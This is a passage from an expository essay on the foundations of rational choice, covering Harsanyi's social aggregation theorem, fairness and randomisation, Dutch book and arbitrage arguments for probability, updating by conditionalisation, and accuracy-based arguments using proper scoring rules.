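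The goods in a weighted sum can also be the utilities of different people. The economist John Harsanyi opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by acknowledging that the old idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities had not withstood criticism. He then used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of lotteries to re-establish it.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem in terms of a social observer, meaning any person or institution that judges what is better for the group. It has three premises:

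- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The observer's preferences also satisfy those axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

Now take any utility functions U₁ to Uₙ that represent the people's preferences by expected utility, and any such function W for the observer. There are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

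W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The indifference half of the Pareto principle gives this formula but allows zero or negative weights. The other half is needed to make them positive. The weights may not be unique, because if two people have identical preferences, you can move weight from one to the other without changing anything.

The proof shows that W must be linear. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of (10, 0) and another gives them (0, 10), and the observer assigns these policies 6 and 4. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 5. The observer also maximises expected utility, so the observer must assign the toss the average of 6 and 4, which is 5. By the indifference condition, every other policy that gives both people 5 must get the same number. W therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line between attainable results,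 which makes it a weighted sum of the two utilities plus a constant. If the constant is zero, the weights here are 0.6 and 0.4.

Lotteries rule out a dent in this case, because the numbers are expected utilities and mixing two lotteries mixes those numbers in the same proportion. The "smaller number" rule that justified choosing (4, 4) now breaks one of the premises. If the observer applies it to final results, the coin toss gets 0 and (4, 4) gets 4, so the observer prefers (4, 4) even though both people expect more from the toss, which violates the Pareto principle. If the observer applies it to expected utilities instead, the rule violates independence, because the toss gets 5 while each of the policies in it gets 0.

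The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers why an observer, in this case an artificial intelligence acting on behalf of humanity, shouldn't have a preference of its own between options when everyone else is indifferent. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that such a system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Then everyone prefers A mixed with a tiny chance of C to B mixed with the same chance of D. An observer who respects unanimous preferences must agree, however tiny the chance, so by continuity it can't prefer B to A. Swapping A and B shows that it can't prefer A to B either.

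The theorem doesn't show that everyone should count equally. If you double all the numbers in one person's utility function, the function still describes the same preferences, but that person's weight halves. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing without a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities might not measure wellbeing. Mongin and Pivato illustrate this with someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. Her utility must rise more from $500 to $1,000 than from nothing to $500. This follows from her attitude to the gamble, so it doesn't show that the second $500 would do her more good than the first. Sen's argument shows that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism. It doesn't rule out that these utilities measure wellbeing, and Mongin and Pivato point out that further axioms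 could connect the two.

Harsanyi's theorem also depends on everyone using the same probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.4. Under a proposed project, Ann would gain 20 units of utility if it rains and lose 25 if it doesn't, while Bob would lose 25 if it rains and gain 20 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 2, so both support the project. But their combined utility would fall by 5 whether or not it rains, so an observer who weights them equally would reject the project. Mongin and Pivato call this kind of agreement spurious, since Ann and Bob agree on the project only because they disagree about both the facts and what would be good.

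### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the observer should maximise expected utility. Two people, A and B, have equal claims to a good that nobody can divide. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, compares the sums:

| | Give it to A | Give it to B | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected utility | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| B's expected utility | 0 | 1 | ½ |
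| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin is no better than giving the good to A under Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better, because it gives B "a fair shake". Independence rules out this preference, since an observer who is indifferent between two options must also be indifferent between either of them and a mixture of the two.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a social observer should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. As Sen noticed, that begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test whether those are the right standards.

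Harsanyi's better reply was that chance had already decided who would be A and who would be B, through accidents of birth and personal history. He asked why an official lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Nobody thinks, for example, that we ought to use genetic engineering to reshuffle everyone's genes at random.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, agree about the genes but deny that the example helps Harsanyi. On their view, one fair draw is valuable but a second adds nothing, so there is no reason to randomise again after nature has done so. They then use a case about transplants against Harsanyi. Suppose surgeons could swap organs without cost or risk, and whenever somebody's kidney failed, the state forced a randomly chosen healthy person to exchange kidneys with the patient. The sum of utilities would be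 the same as if the patient had kept the failed kidney, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the two outcomes equally, although most people would find the policy appalling.

They also offer an alternative to the weighted sum that keeps the Pareto principle but replaces independence with weaker conditions and a preference for fair randomisation. Social welfare then has to be a quadratic function of people's utilities, such as U₁ × U₂. In Diamond's example, this product is 0 if the good goes to A or to B for certain, and ¼ if a coin toss decides who gets it.

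If A wins the toss, a society that applies the same formula again will toss again, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal give an example in which the society would break its plan in a less obvious way. Two people need a medicine that only one can have, worth 10 units of utility, and they have two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to whoever gets it, and two are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the medicine and split the money equally, which gives each person an expected utility of 7, so the product of their expected utilities is 49. Promising all the money to the loser would give each of them 6.5, and a product of only 42.25. But after the toss, splitting the money gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, while giving it all to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30, so a society that recalculated then would abandon the plan.

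Epstein and Segal answer that the society shouldn't start afresh, because the loser had a fair chance and this should affect the weight each person gets from then on. This is a reasonable view of fairness, but like the resolute pizza customer's approach, it conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that only what can still happen matters to a rational choice.

One can also defend the coin toss without giving up Harsanyi's premises, by treating unfairness as part of the outcome. If B is worse off losing without a toss than losing after one, the toss gives a higher weighted sum. But, as with the traveller who values the route, redescribing the outcomes also means that the theorem rules out fewer preferences.

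## Sure losses from bets and the laws of probability

An agent can also trade tickets that pay money only in certain circumstances, such as one that pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $1 if it lands tails. An agent that trades them at inconsistent rates can waste money, much as Alice wasted apples. The consistent rates for these tickets are probabilities.

Suppose a heads ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays $1 if it lands tails. An agent will buy or sell any number of heads tickets at 60 cents each and tails tickets at 70 cents each. An opponent can sell it one of each for $1.30. The pair always returns $1, so the agent loses 30 cents however the coin lands. If its prices were 60 and 30 cents, an opponent could buy one of each for 90 cents, and the agent would always lose 10 cents.

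The same problem arises with goods other than money. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky offers an agent who gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7 a gamble that yields 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands. The agent values the gamble at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it trades a whole apple for the gamble.

### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti published the general result in 1931. He imagined a bookmaker who must name a price for every bet and then accept it in either direction. His paper was a discursive argument in Italian, which Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, restates in modern notation with a full proof. With finitely many circumstances and gambles, the theorem is:

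There is a probability distribution p under which the agent's price for every gamble equals its expected value if and only if no combination of purchases and sales at those prices loses money in every circumstance. The expected value of a gamble X is the sum of p(s) × X(s) over all circumstances s.

A ticket on an event pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its expected value in dollars is the event's probability. An agent that prices a ticket on every event therefore avoids a sure loss exactly when its prices obey three laws. No price is negative, a ticket on an event that is certain has a price of $1, and if two events can't both happen, the price of a ticket on "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.

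One half of the proof is the converse result that Lehman and Kemeny published, which rests on every bet at such prices having an expected value of zero. The other half has a recipe for each law:

- An agent with a price of −5 cents for a ticket would pay somebody 5 cents to take it, and the ticket can only cost the agent more.
- An agent that prices a certain event at 90 cents would sell the ticket for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1.
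- Suppose an agent prices rain at 30 cents, snow at 20 cents and "rain or snow" at 60 cents, where it can't do both. It would buy the combined ticket for 60 cents and sell the other two for 50. The payouts cancel, and it is 10 cents down.

These recipes aren't enough when an agent prices only some events, or when it prices gambles with several possible payouts. In those cases, the separating hyperplane theorem supplies the probabilities.

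Small pricing mistakes lead only to small sure losses, provided that the opponent can't raise the stakes without limit. If an agent prices heads at 52 cents and tails at 50, an opponent who may trade only one ticket of each kind can make a sure profit of 2 cents, and cutting each price by a cent would remove the problem. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) proves more generally that if an agent's prices allow only small sure gains at its expense, relative to the stakes, those prices are close to expected values under some set of probabilities, with an error proportional to the gains.

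### Conditional tickets

A conditional ticket on A given B pays $1 if both happen and nothing if B happens without A. If B doesn't happen, the seller refunds the price. Yudkowsky considers an agent that prices a ticket on B at 60 cents, a conditional ticket on A given B at 70 cents, and a ticket on "A and B" at 20 cents. The first two look expensive compared with the third, so an opponent sells ten of each of those and buys ten of the third. The opponent's gains are:

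| | B doesn't happen | B happens without A | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 10 tickets on B | +$6 | −$4 | −$4 |
| Sells 10 conditional tickets | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Buys 10 tickets on "A and B" | −$2 | −$2 | +$8 |
| Total | +$4 | +$1 | +$1 |

The opponent can even out these profits by selling only seven tickets on B, and then makes $2.20 in every case. The same method works for any prices. Let x be the price of the ticket on B, y that of the conditional ticket, and z that of the ticket on "A and B". The opponent sells y tickets on B and one conditional ticket, and buys one ticket on "A and B". If B doesn't happen, the profit is xy − z. If B happens, the opponent gets y for the conditional ticket but pays out y on the others, so the profit is still xy − z, and if A happens too, the two remaining payouts cancel. If xy − z is negative, the opponent reverses all the trades. The agent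 is safe only if z = xy, which is the usual rule for conditional probability:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B).

With the first two prices at 60 and 70 cents, the third has to be 42 cents.

### The fundamental theorem of asset pricing

In finance, an arbitrage is a set of trades that makes money without risk. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) describes a market in which an apple costs $1 today and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader sells an orange today at $3 for delivery tomorrow, spends $2 on two apples, and keeps the other dollar. Tomorrow she has to buy an orange for $1, but her apples will be worth at least $2.

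The fundamental theorem of asset pricing, in the version Skyrms uses, tells us when this is possible. A trader can take out money today without risking a loss tomorrow if and only if today's prices are not a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible price lists, with no weight negative. Here the weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 for apples, and w₁ + w₂ = 3 for oranges.

Proving the theorem takes a separation argument, because counting equations and unknowns can show that some weights exist but not that they are non-negative. Here, the two equations in two unknowns have the solution w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −2, even though the trader can make a riskless profit. On a graph of possible prices, the non-negative weighted sums of tomorrow's price lists form a wedge, and today's prices lie outside it. The line on which an orange costs exactly two apples separates today's prices from the wedge.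 It also gives the trader her strategy of buying two apples for every orange she sells.

If the market also sells a guaranteed dollar tomorrow for a dollar today, the weights must add up to 1, which makes them a probability distribution. (If there is interest, the theorem applies to discounted prices.) A betting ticket is an asset that will be worth either $1 or nothing, so de Finetti's theorem is a special case of this one. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, calls the two theorems "one statement with several names". Maggis quotes a complaint that finance theorists, who developed their version in the 1970s, seldom credit de Finetti with finding it forty years earlier.

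The versions differ in what they forbid. Financial economists usually also want to rule out trades that can't lose and might gain. For finitely many circumstances, Albanese and Maggis both show that this requires a distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. De Finetti's condition is weaker because it rules out only sure losses. An agent that sells rain tickets for nothing can't gain and may lose, but it meets his condition because it breaks even if the day is dry.

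The philosopher Abner Shimony argued for the stricter condition in 1955. Alan Hájek points out in his survey *Dutch Book Arguments* that this condition conflicts with the standard account of learning. Under that account, someone who becomes certain of B has to give "not B" a probability of zero, although "not B" is still logically possible.

The gap is wider when there are infinitely many circumstances. Suppose someone picks a positive whole number n, and a ticket pays 1/n dollars. An agent that sells this ticket for nothing loses money whichever number is picked. But the loss can be arbitrarily small, so it doesn't meet de Finetti's definition, which requires the loss to exceed some fixed positive amount in every case. Zero is even the ticket's expected value if each number has a probability of zero while all of them together have a probability of 1. De Finetti accepted such distributions,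 though most mathematicians exclude them. For markets in general, *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* describes the absence of arbitrage and the existence of suitable probabilities as only "essentially equivalent", and much of the later work in the field has gone into finding exact versions.

### From prices to beliefs

Both theorems are about prices. They apply to an agent's beliefs only if we assume that it would pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket exactly when it is 60% confident of winning. This assumption is reasonable only if a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every circumstance.

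Suppose a farmer thinks a drought is as likely as not, but a dollar would be worth three times as much to her in a drought as in a normal year. For small bets, her fair price q for a $1 drought ticket satisfies

0.5 × 3 × (1 − q) = 0.5 × 1 × q,

so q is 75 cents. Her price for a ticket on a normal year is 25 cents by the same reasoning. These prices add up to $1 and leave her open to no sure loss, but they don't match her beliefs. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium*, interpret the probabilities that one can read off prices as products of probability and marginal utility, the value of one more dollar. An observer who sees only the farmer's bets can't separate the two. She might instead be 75% confident of a drought and value money equally in either case.

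An obvious repair is to make the bets pay in utility instead of money. Hájek points out that utility is usually defined through a representation theorem like Ramsey's, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Once we have that theorem, the bets add little. His objection has force unless there is a way to measure utility without first assuming probabilities, or an argument for the laws of probability that doesn't rely on preferences, such as one based on the accuracy of beliefs.

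The philosopher Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that even an agent who values money evenly needn't bet at prices that match its degrees of belief. Take someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and, incoherently, only 20% confident that it won't. If his prices match his beliefs, he should be happy to sell a ticket that pays £100 for rain at £65, since he thinks it is worth £60. But weighting his possible gains by his degrees of belief gives

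0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8,

so he should refuse. Hedden thinks the second calculation is the right one, and he shows that some incoherent agents who use it never accept a set of bets with a sure loss.

The blog post *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* replies that such agents still choose strictly dominated options. Hedden's own example has three possible worlds. The agent's confidence is 0.7 in the first and 0 in "the second or third", but 0.8 in "the first or second" and 0 in the third. Option A yields 78 units of utility in the first world and 77 in the others. Option B yields 74 in the first two and 75 in the third. A is better in every world, but the agent values it at 0.7 × 78 = 54.6 and B at 0.8 × 74 = 59.2.

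The post proves that an agent who calculates in this way ranks every strictly dominated option below the one that dominates it if and only if its degrees of belief are probabilities multiplied by some constant greater than 0 and at most 1. The result doesn't determine the constant, because halving every degree of belief changes none of the agent's choices. To show that an event that is certain should get 1 rather than, say, ½, the post has to return to the ordinary betting rule. This seems to be a good answer to Hedden, since a sure loss is objectionable only as an example of a dominated choice.

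### What the sure loss is evidence of

Prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain. An agent that prices heads at 60 cents and tails at 70 would make 30 cents for certain if someone bought both tickets from it. Hájek calls this a "Czech Book" and asks why the possible loss should count against the agent more than the possible gain counts in its favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers that agents should accept bets that are better than fair, as well as fair ones. A coherent agent that thinks each ticket is worth 50 cents would then also sell them at 60 and 70, so it can make the same sure gain without being open to the loss.

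Ramsey seems to have thought the problem was the inconsistency, not the loss itself. He wrote that someone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability would make choices that depended on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". A heads ticket and a tails ticket together pay exactly a dollar, but our agent values them at a total of $1.30 when they are offered separately. On this reading, the agent is already inconsistent before the bookmaker's bets reveal it.

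This fits the coin very well but other cases less well. Suppose someone doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and is 90% confident that the theorem is true. Since it can't be false, she would be certain to lose 10 cents if she sold a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the theorem is true. But she hasn't valued one thing in two ways, and given what she knows, 90% confidence may be more sensible than complete certainty. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the laws of probability are a standard for ideal agents who know every logical truth. That position is consistent, but it makes the sure loss a weaker criticism of people who don't know every logical truth.

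### Accepting bets together

The recipe against non-additive prices works only if the agent accepts several bets at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He would risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance to buy a newspaper as well, but not on both, because he might have to walk home. Placing one bet can also make another less attractive. In Hájek's example, he is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates it when he bets on politics. Once he has bet on Labour, a bet on her mood looks much worse.

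Measuring outcomes in utility handles the bus example, since the second bet is worth less to the man once he has made the first. But the value of one bet still depends on the others, and a theorem restricted to bets that don't interact would not cover some incoherent agents. The assumption seems harmless for finite sets of small bets on matters such as coins and rain.

Betting arguments are much less safe when they involve infinitely many bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined in 2004 that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. She is better off eating each piece, whatever she does with the others, but if she eats them all, she is expelled. They conclude that a perfectly rational agent can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book. This matters for countable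 additivity, the law that extends the addition rule to infinitely many incompatible events, because the betting argument for it needs infinitely many bets. De Finetti and Savage both declined to treat countable additivity as a requirement of rationality.

### Separate buying and selling prices

Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking what "crazy bookie" would buy and sell bets at the same price, and he agrees that doing so is a bad idea in real life. Dealers buy at lower prices than they sell. A private person may also value the two sides of a bet differently, because a buyer pays now and has to wait to collect. Sometimes an agent doesn't know enough to name a single price.

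Suppose an agent will pay up to 40 cents for a rain ticket and will sell one for 60 cents or more, and has the same two prices for a dry day. An opponent who buys both tickets pays $1.20 for a dollar, and one who sells both gets 80 cents and owes a dollar. Neither can profit for certain. But every probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6 fits the agent's prices equally well. The theorem for two prices is:

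The agent is safe from a sure loss if and only if, under at least one probability distribution, the expected value of every gamble is no lower than the agent's buying price and no higher than its selling price.

Under such a distribution, no trade the agent accepts has a negative expected gain, so no combination of trades can lose in every circumstance. If the agent raised its buying prices to 55 cents for rain and 50 cents for a dry day, it would pay $1.05 for a guaranteed dollar, and no distribution would fit those prices. *Asset Pricing in an Imperfect World* (2014) extends the result to markets with trading costs and restrictions, where prices are coherent exactly when at least one suitable probability measure exists.

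In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley made this the basis of a general theory, which requires more than avoiding a sure loss. Suppose an agent would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays if it rains, but at most 20 cents for one that pays if it rains or snows. These prices don't expose the agent to a sure loss, but the second ticket pays whenever the first does, so the agent should be willing to pay at least 30 cents for it. In Walley's theory, an agent is coherent when, for some set of probability distributions, its buying price for each bet is the bet's lowest expected value in the set and its selling price is the highest.

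An agent can avoid a sure loss without narrowing its beliefs to a single probability. De Finetti's theorem yields a single probability only because it requires the bookmaker to buy and sell at the same price. Walley's agent may refuse both to buy and to sell a rain ticket at 50 cents. The sure-loss argument doesn't settle whether such gaps in preference harm the agent in other ways.

### Betting against a change of mind

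The bets so far all take place at one time, so they constrain an agent's current conditional prices but not how it changes its prices when it learns something. The usual rule for learning is conditionalisation, which says that when an agent learns B and nothing more, its new probability for A should be its old probability for A given B. David Lewis devised a betting argument for this rule, and Paul Teller first published the argument in 1973.

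Suppose an agent gives B a probability of 0.5 and A given B a probability of 0.7, but plans to price A at only 0.5 if it learns that B is true. Its gains in cents are as follows:

| The agent's trades | If B is true | If B is false |
|---|---|---|
| Today, buys a conditional ticket on A given B for 70 cents | −70 | 0 |
| Today, pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if B is true | +10 | −10 |
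| Tomorrow, if B is true, sells the ticket on A back for 50 cents | +50 | no trade |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

Each trade is fair by the agent's own prices at the time. Without the side bet on B, the agent would lose 20 cents if B were true and break even otherwise. The side bet spreads that loss over both cases. In general the agent loses

(P(A given B) − the new price of A) × P(B),

which here is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents. If it planned to raise its price for A above 70 cents, the opponent would reverse all the trades. The agent doesn't even have to deal in conditional tickets, since it can put one together from a ticket on "A and B" for 35 cents and a ticket that pays 70 cents if B is false, which also costs 35 cents. Skyrms proved the converse in 1987: an agent that conditionalises is safe from this kind of book.

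An agent that foresees selling the ticket on A for 50 cents if B is true might decide not to pay 70 cents for it now. Patrick Maher defended this way of avoiding the loss in 1992, and Skyrms replied a year later with a way for the bookmaker to guarantee a profit anyway. Maher then argued that accepting a sure loss is irrational only if the agent could have chosen something better. This is much the same dispute as the one about sophisticated choosers and money pumps.

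### Does the agent need a plan?

Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that the opponent must know in advance how the agent will break the rule. Suppose the agent has no plan, and on learning B might price A at either 50 or 90 cents. An opponent who has sold the agent the conditional ticket for 70 cents gains if the price falls but loses if it rises. So the argument counts against planning to depart from conditionalisation, but not against departing from it without a plan.

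The opponent has more ways to guarantee a loss if the agent also bets on its own future prices. Skyrms shows that to avoid a sure loss, the agent must then set today's probability equal to the expected value of tomorrow's. The agent's probability for A today, given that it will price A at 90 cents tomorrow, must be 0.9. Van Fraassen called this principle Reflection and gave a betting argument for it in 1984.

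But there are cases where obeying Reflection would be foolish. In an example from Christensen, a man has taken a drug that will convince him in an hour that he can fly, though he won't be able to. He would now sell for one cent a ticket that pays $1 if he can fly, and in an hour he will buy it back for 99 cents. He can foresee this loss, but it gives him no reason to believe that he will be able to fly. He should keep his present opinion and have a friend hold his money so that he can't buy the ticket back. A predictable loss over time may show only that an agent has good reason to distrust its later self. Lewis's argument is more convincing for an agent that expects to stay clear-headed, because if its plan exposed it to a sure loss, it would be planning to reject its own present view of what B would show.

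### Conditional bets and learning

The argument also treats the price of a conditional bet as the agent's conditional probability, but the two can differ, as in an example Hájek adapts from Colin Howson. If the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never know, because it is good at hiding. So your probability for "I will know that the CIA is spying on me", given that it is, should be low. But you would pay almost $1 for a bet that pays $1 if you know, and that takes effect only once you find out that the CIA is spying, because by then you will know.

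Here B can be true without the agent learning it, but Lewis's bets only work if the agent learns either that B is true or that it is false, and nothing else relevant. Dmitri Gallow (2019) showed that when the things an agent might learn overlap, even conditionalising can lead to a sure loss. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind door 1, 2 or 3, and a host will tell you either "it's behind 1 or 2" or "it's behind 2 or 3", choosing at random if both are true. If you conditionalise on what he tells you, your probability for door 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever he says. Anyone who knows this can pay you 33 cents today for a ticket worth $1 if the prize is behind door 2, then sell it back to you for 50 cents tomorrow.

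The remedy is to conditionalise on the fact that the host said it, as well as on what he said. He is certain to say "1 or 2" if the prize is behind door 1, but has only an even chance of saying it if the prize is behind door 2. Door 2 therefore keeps its probability of 1/3, and the sure loss disappears. But you need to know in advance everything he might say and how likely he would be to say it for each place the prize could be. Skyrms, following Richard Jeffrey, stresses that learning often doesn't fit this pattern. Someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain of any statement that describes what she saw. Her probabilities today should still be an average of those she might have tomorrow, but Lewis's argument doesn't determine what tomorrow's should be if she has no such statement to conditionalise on.

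## Arguments for probability without betting

A sure loss is a practical problem, and some philosophers doubt that it reveals anything wrong with the beliefs behind it. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected in 1979 that whether someone's beliefs would lose her money has no bearing on whether they are true. Two other results derive the laws of probability without bets. One concerns the accuracy of beliefs, and the other, Cox's theorem, how to combine them.

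### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Its error is the difference between the credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors, so lower scores are better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. Another pair of credences does better:

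| Credences in heads and tails | Score if heads | Score if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 | 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |

The second pair adds up to 1, as probability requires, and it is more accurate however the coin lands.

De Finetti proved the general result for squared errors, but his version still used money. A miser receives a dollar for announcing some numbers and has to pay part of it back, depending on their score. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, removed the money. He argued that accuracy is to credences what truth is to outright beliefs, so credences that are less accurate than some alternative in every possible circumstance are defective as beliefs, whatever the agent wants.

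### The nearest coherent point

An agent's credences in heads and tails are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a graph. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs of credences are the points on the straight line between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's point to the true outcome's point.

The agent's point, (0.6, 0.7), lies above the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.45, 0.55). The path between these points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the old point to either truth equals the squared distance from the new point plus the squared length of the path, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. Moving there would therefore improve the agent's score by exactly 0.045 in both cases.

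With more propositions, the coherent credences are all the weighted averages of the possible truths. They form a convex set, and the nearest point in it to any outside point is closer than that outside point to every possible truth. In an example adapted from Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, someone is 95% confident of heavy rain but only 55% confident of rain. The nearest coherent credences are 75% for both:

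| | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

The improvement now varies from case to case, but it is always at least the squared distance between the two points, 0.08.

### Strictly proper scores

This argument would be of limited interest if it worked only for squared errors. It also works for other scores that are strictly proper, which means that an agent with a probability of p for some event expects the lowest penalty from announcing p and a higher one from announcing anything else. Someone who is 60% confident of rain expects a squared error of

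0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

if she announces 0.6. If she announces 0.65, she expects 0.2425.

The theorem of Predd and colleagues covers finitely many propositions and any continuous, strictly proper score that adds up the penalties for each:

If an agent's credences break the laws of probability, some coherent credences have a lower total penalty in every possible circumstance. If its credences are coherent, any other credences have a higher total penalty in at least one circumstance.

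The second half is the converse, that no rival credences do at least as well as coherent ones in every circumstance. Without it, inaccuracy would be no reason to prefer coherent credences. The proof resembles the one for bets. If some rival credences did at least as well as an agent's coherent ones in every circumstance, their expected penalty, by the agent's own probabilities, would be no higher than that of the agent's credences. But strict propriety means that every rival has a higher expected penalty. The proof of the first half replaces squared distance with a different measure of divergence for each score, and the nearest coherent point by that measure is again better in every case.

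The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln(c) for a credence of c in a truth and −ln(1 − c) for a credence of c in a falsehood. Credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails incur a total penalty of about 1.71 if the coin lands heads and 1.27 if it lands tails. Credences of 0.45 in heads and 0.55 in tails reduce these totals to about 1.60 and 1.20.

Adding up the errors without squaring them changes the result, because no pair of credences can then beat another in both cases. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 scores 1.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails, which add up to 2, as the two scores do for any pair of credences. This score isn't strictly proper, because someone who is 60% confident of rain expects an error of 0.48 from announcing 0.6 but only 0.4 from announcing that rain is certain.

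Adding up unsquared errors penalizes the sensible credences for a fair die. Giving each face a credence of 1/6 produces an error of 5/6 for the face that comes up and 1/6 for each of the other five, for a total of about 1.67. Giving every face a credence of 0 produces a total error of 1, whichever face comes up. By this measure, it is always more accurate to be certain that the die won't land on any of its faces.

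### Does the choice of score assume the conclusion?

Whether incoherent credences are dominated thus depends on how we measure accuracy, and a critic may suspect that defenders of probability chose their measure to get the answer they want. In 1998, Joyce tried to avoid this objection by arguing for six general conditions on any measure of inaccuracy. Some are hard to dispute, such as the condition that moving one credence closer to the truth, while leaving the rest unchanged, makes the whole set more accurate.

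That condition alone rules out calibration, which compares each of an agent's credences with how often propositions given that credence are true. Suppose two of four propositions are true. Credences of ½ in all four are perfectly calibrated. Credences of 1 in both truths and of 0.1 and 0 in the falsehoods are slightly miscalibrated, even though each is closer to the truth.

Other conditions are more controversial. Joyce required that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate. Measuring inaccuracy by adding up unsquared errors violates this condition. For example, if the coin lands heads, credences in heads and tails of (0.6, 0.7) and (0.45, 0.55) both have a total error of 1.1, and so does the pair halfway between them. Patrick Maher argued in 2002 that adding up unsquared errors is a natural way to measure inaccuracy, so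 the condition needs a better defence.

In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce conceded that his original conditions were not all well justified and that he hadn't adequately defended the converse. He gave a different argument for strict propriety. For any set of probabilities, a person could learn that they are the objective chances and know nothing else relevant. It would then be reasonable for her to adopt them as her credences. But if the score weren't strictly proper, some such person would expect other credences to be at least as accurate as her own. Joyce thinks her credences would then undermine themselves, and that a good measure of accuracy shouldn't have this effect on clearly reasonable credences.

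This assumes that coherent credences are sometimes reasonable, which is much weaker than assuming that incoherent ones never are. The theorem connects the two claims. The critic still has a point, because the argument assumes that no coherent set of credences can be ruled out in advance but doesn't assume the same for incoherent ones. The argument should persuade someone who is undecided about incoherent credences but accepts that known chances should guide belief. Someone who rejects strict propriety could resist it, but would need a measure of accuracy that handles cases like the die sensibly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, strictly proper scores are now the most common choice in arguments of this kind.

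### How accuracy differs from betting

Mathematically, the accuracy and betting arguments pick out the same credences. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes the two criteria as equivalent, even for conditional probabilities, and reports that every bounded, continuous and strictly proper score gives the same set of coherent assessments. In *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove that coherence under a large class of strictly proper scores is equivalent to coherence in betting.

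The coin example shows how close the connection is. For each proposition, the improvement in the Brier score from replacing a credence f with a credence g is

2 × (f − g) × ((f + g)/2 − truth value).

This is also the profit from selling 2 × (f − g) tickets at a price halfway between f and g. For the move from (0.6, 0.7) to (0.45, 0.55), a bookmaker would sell 0.3 of a heads ticket at 52.5 cents per full ticket and 0.3 of a tails ticket at 62.5 cents per full ticket. The bookmaker would collect 34.5 cents and pay out 30, for a profit of $0.045, and the agent's accuracy improves by the same 0.045. An agent that bet by its original credences would buy those tickets.

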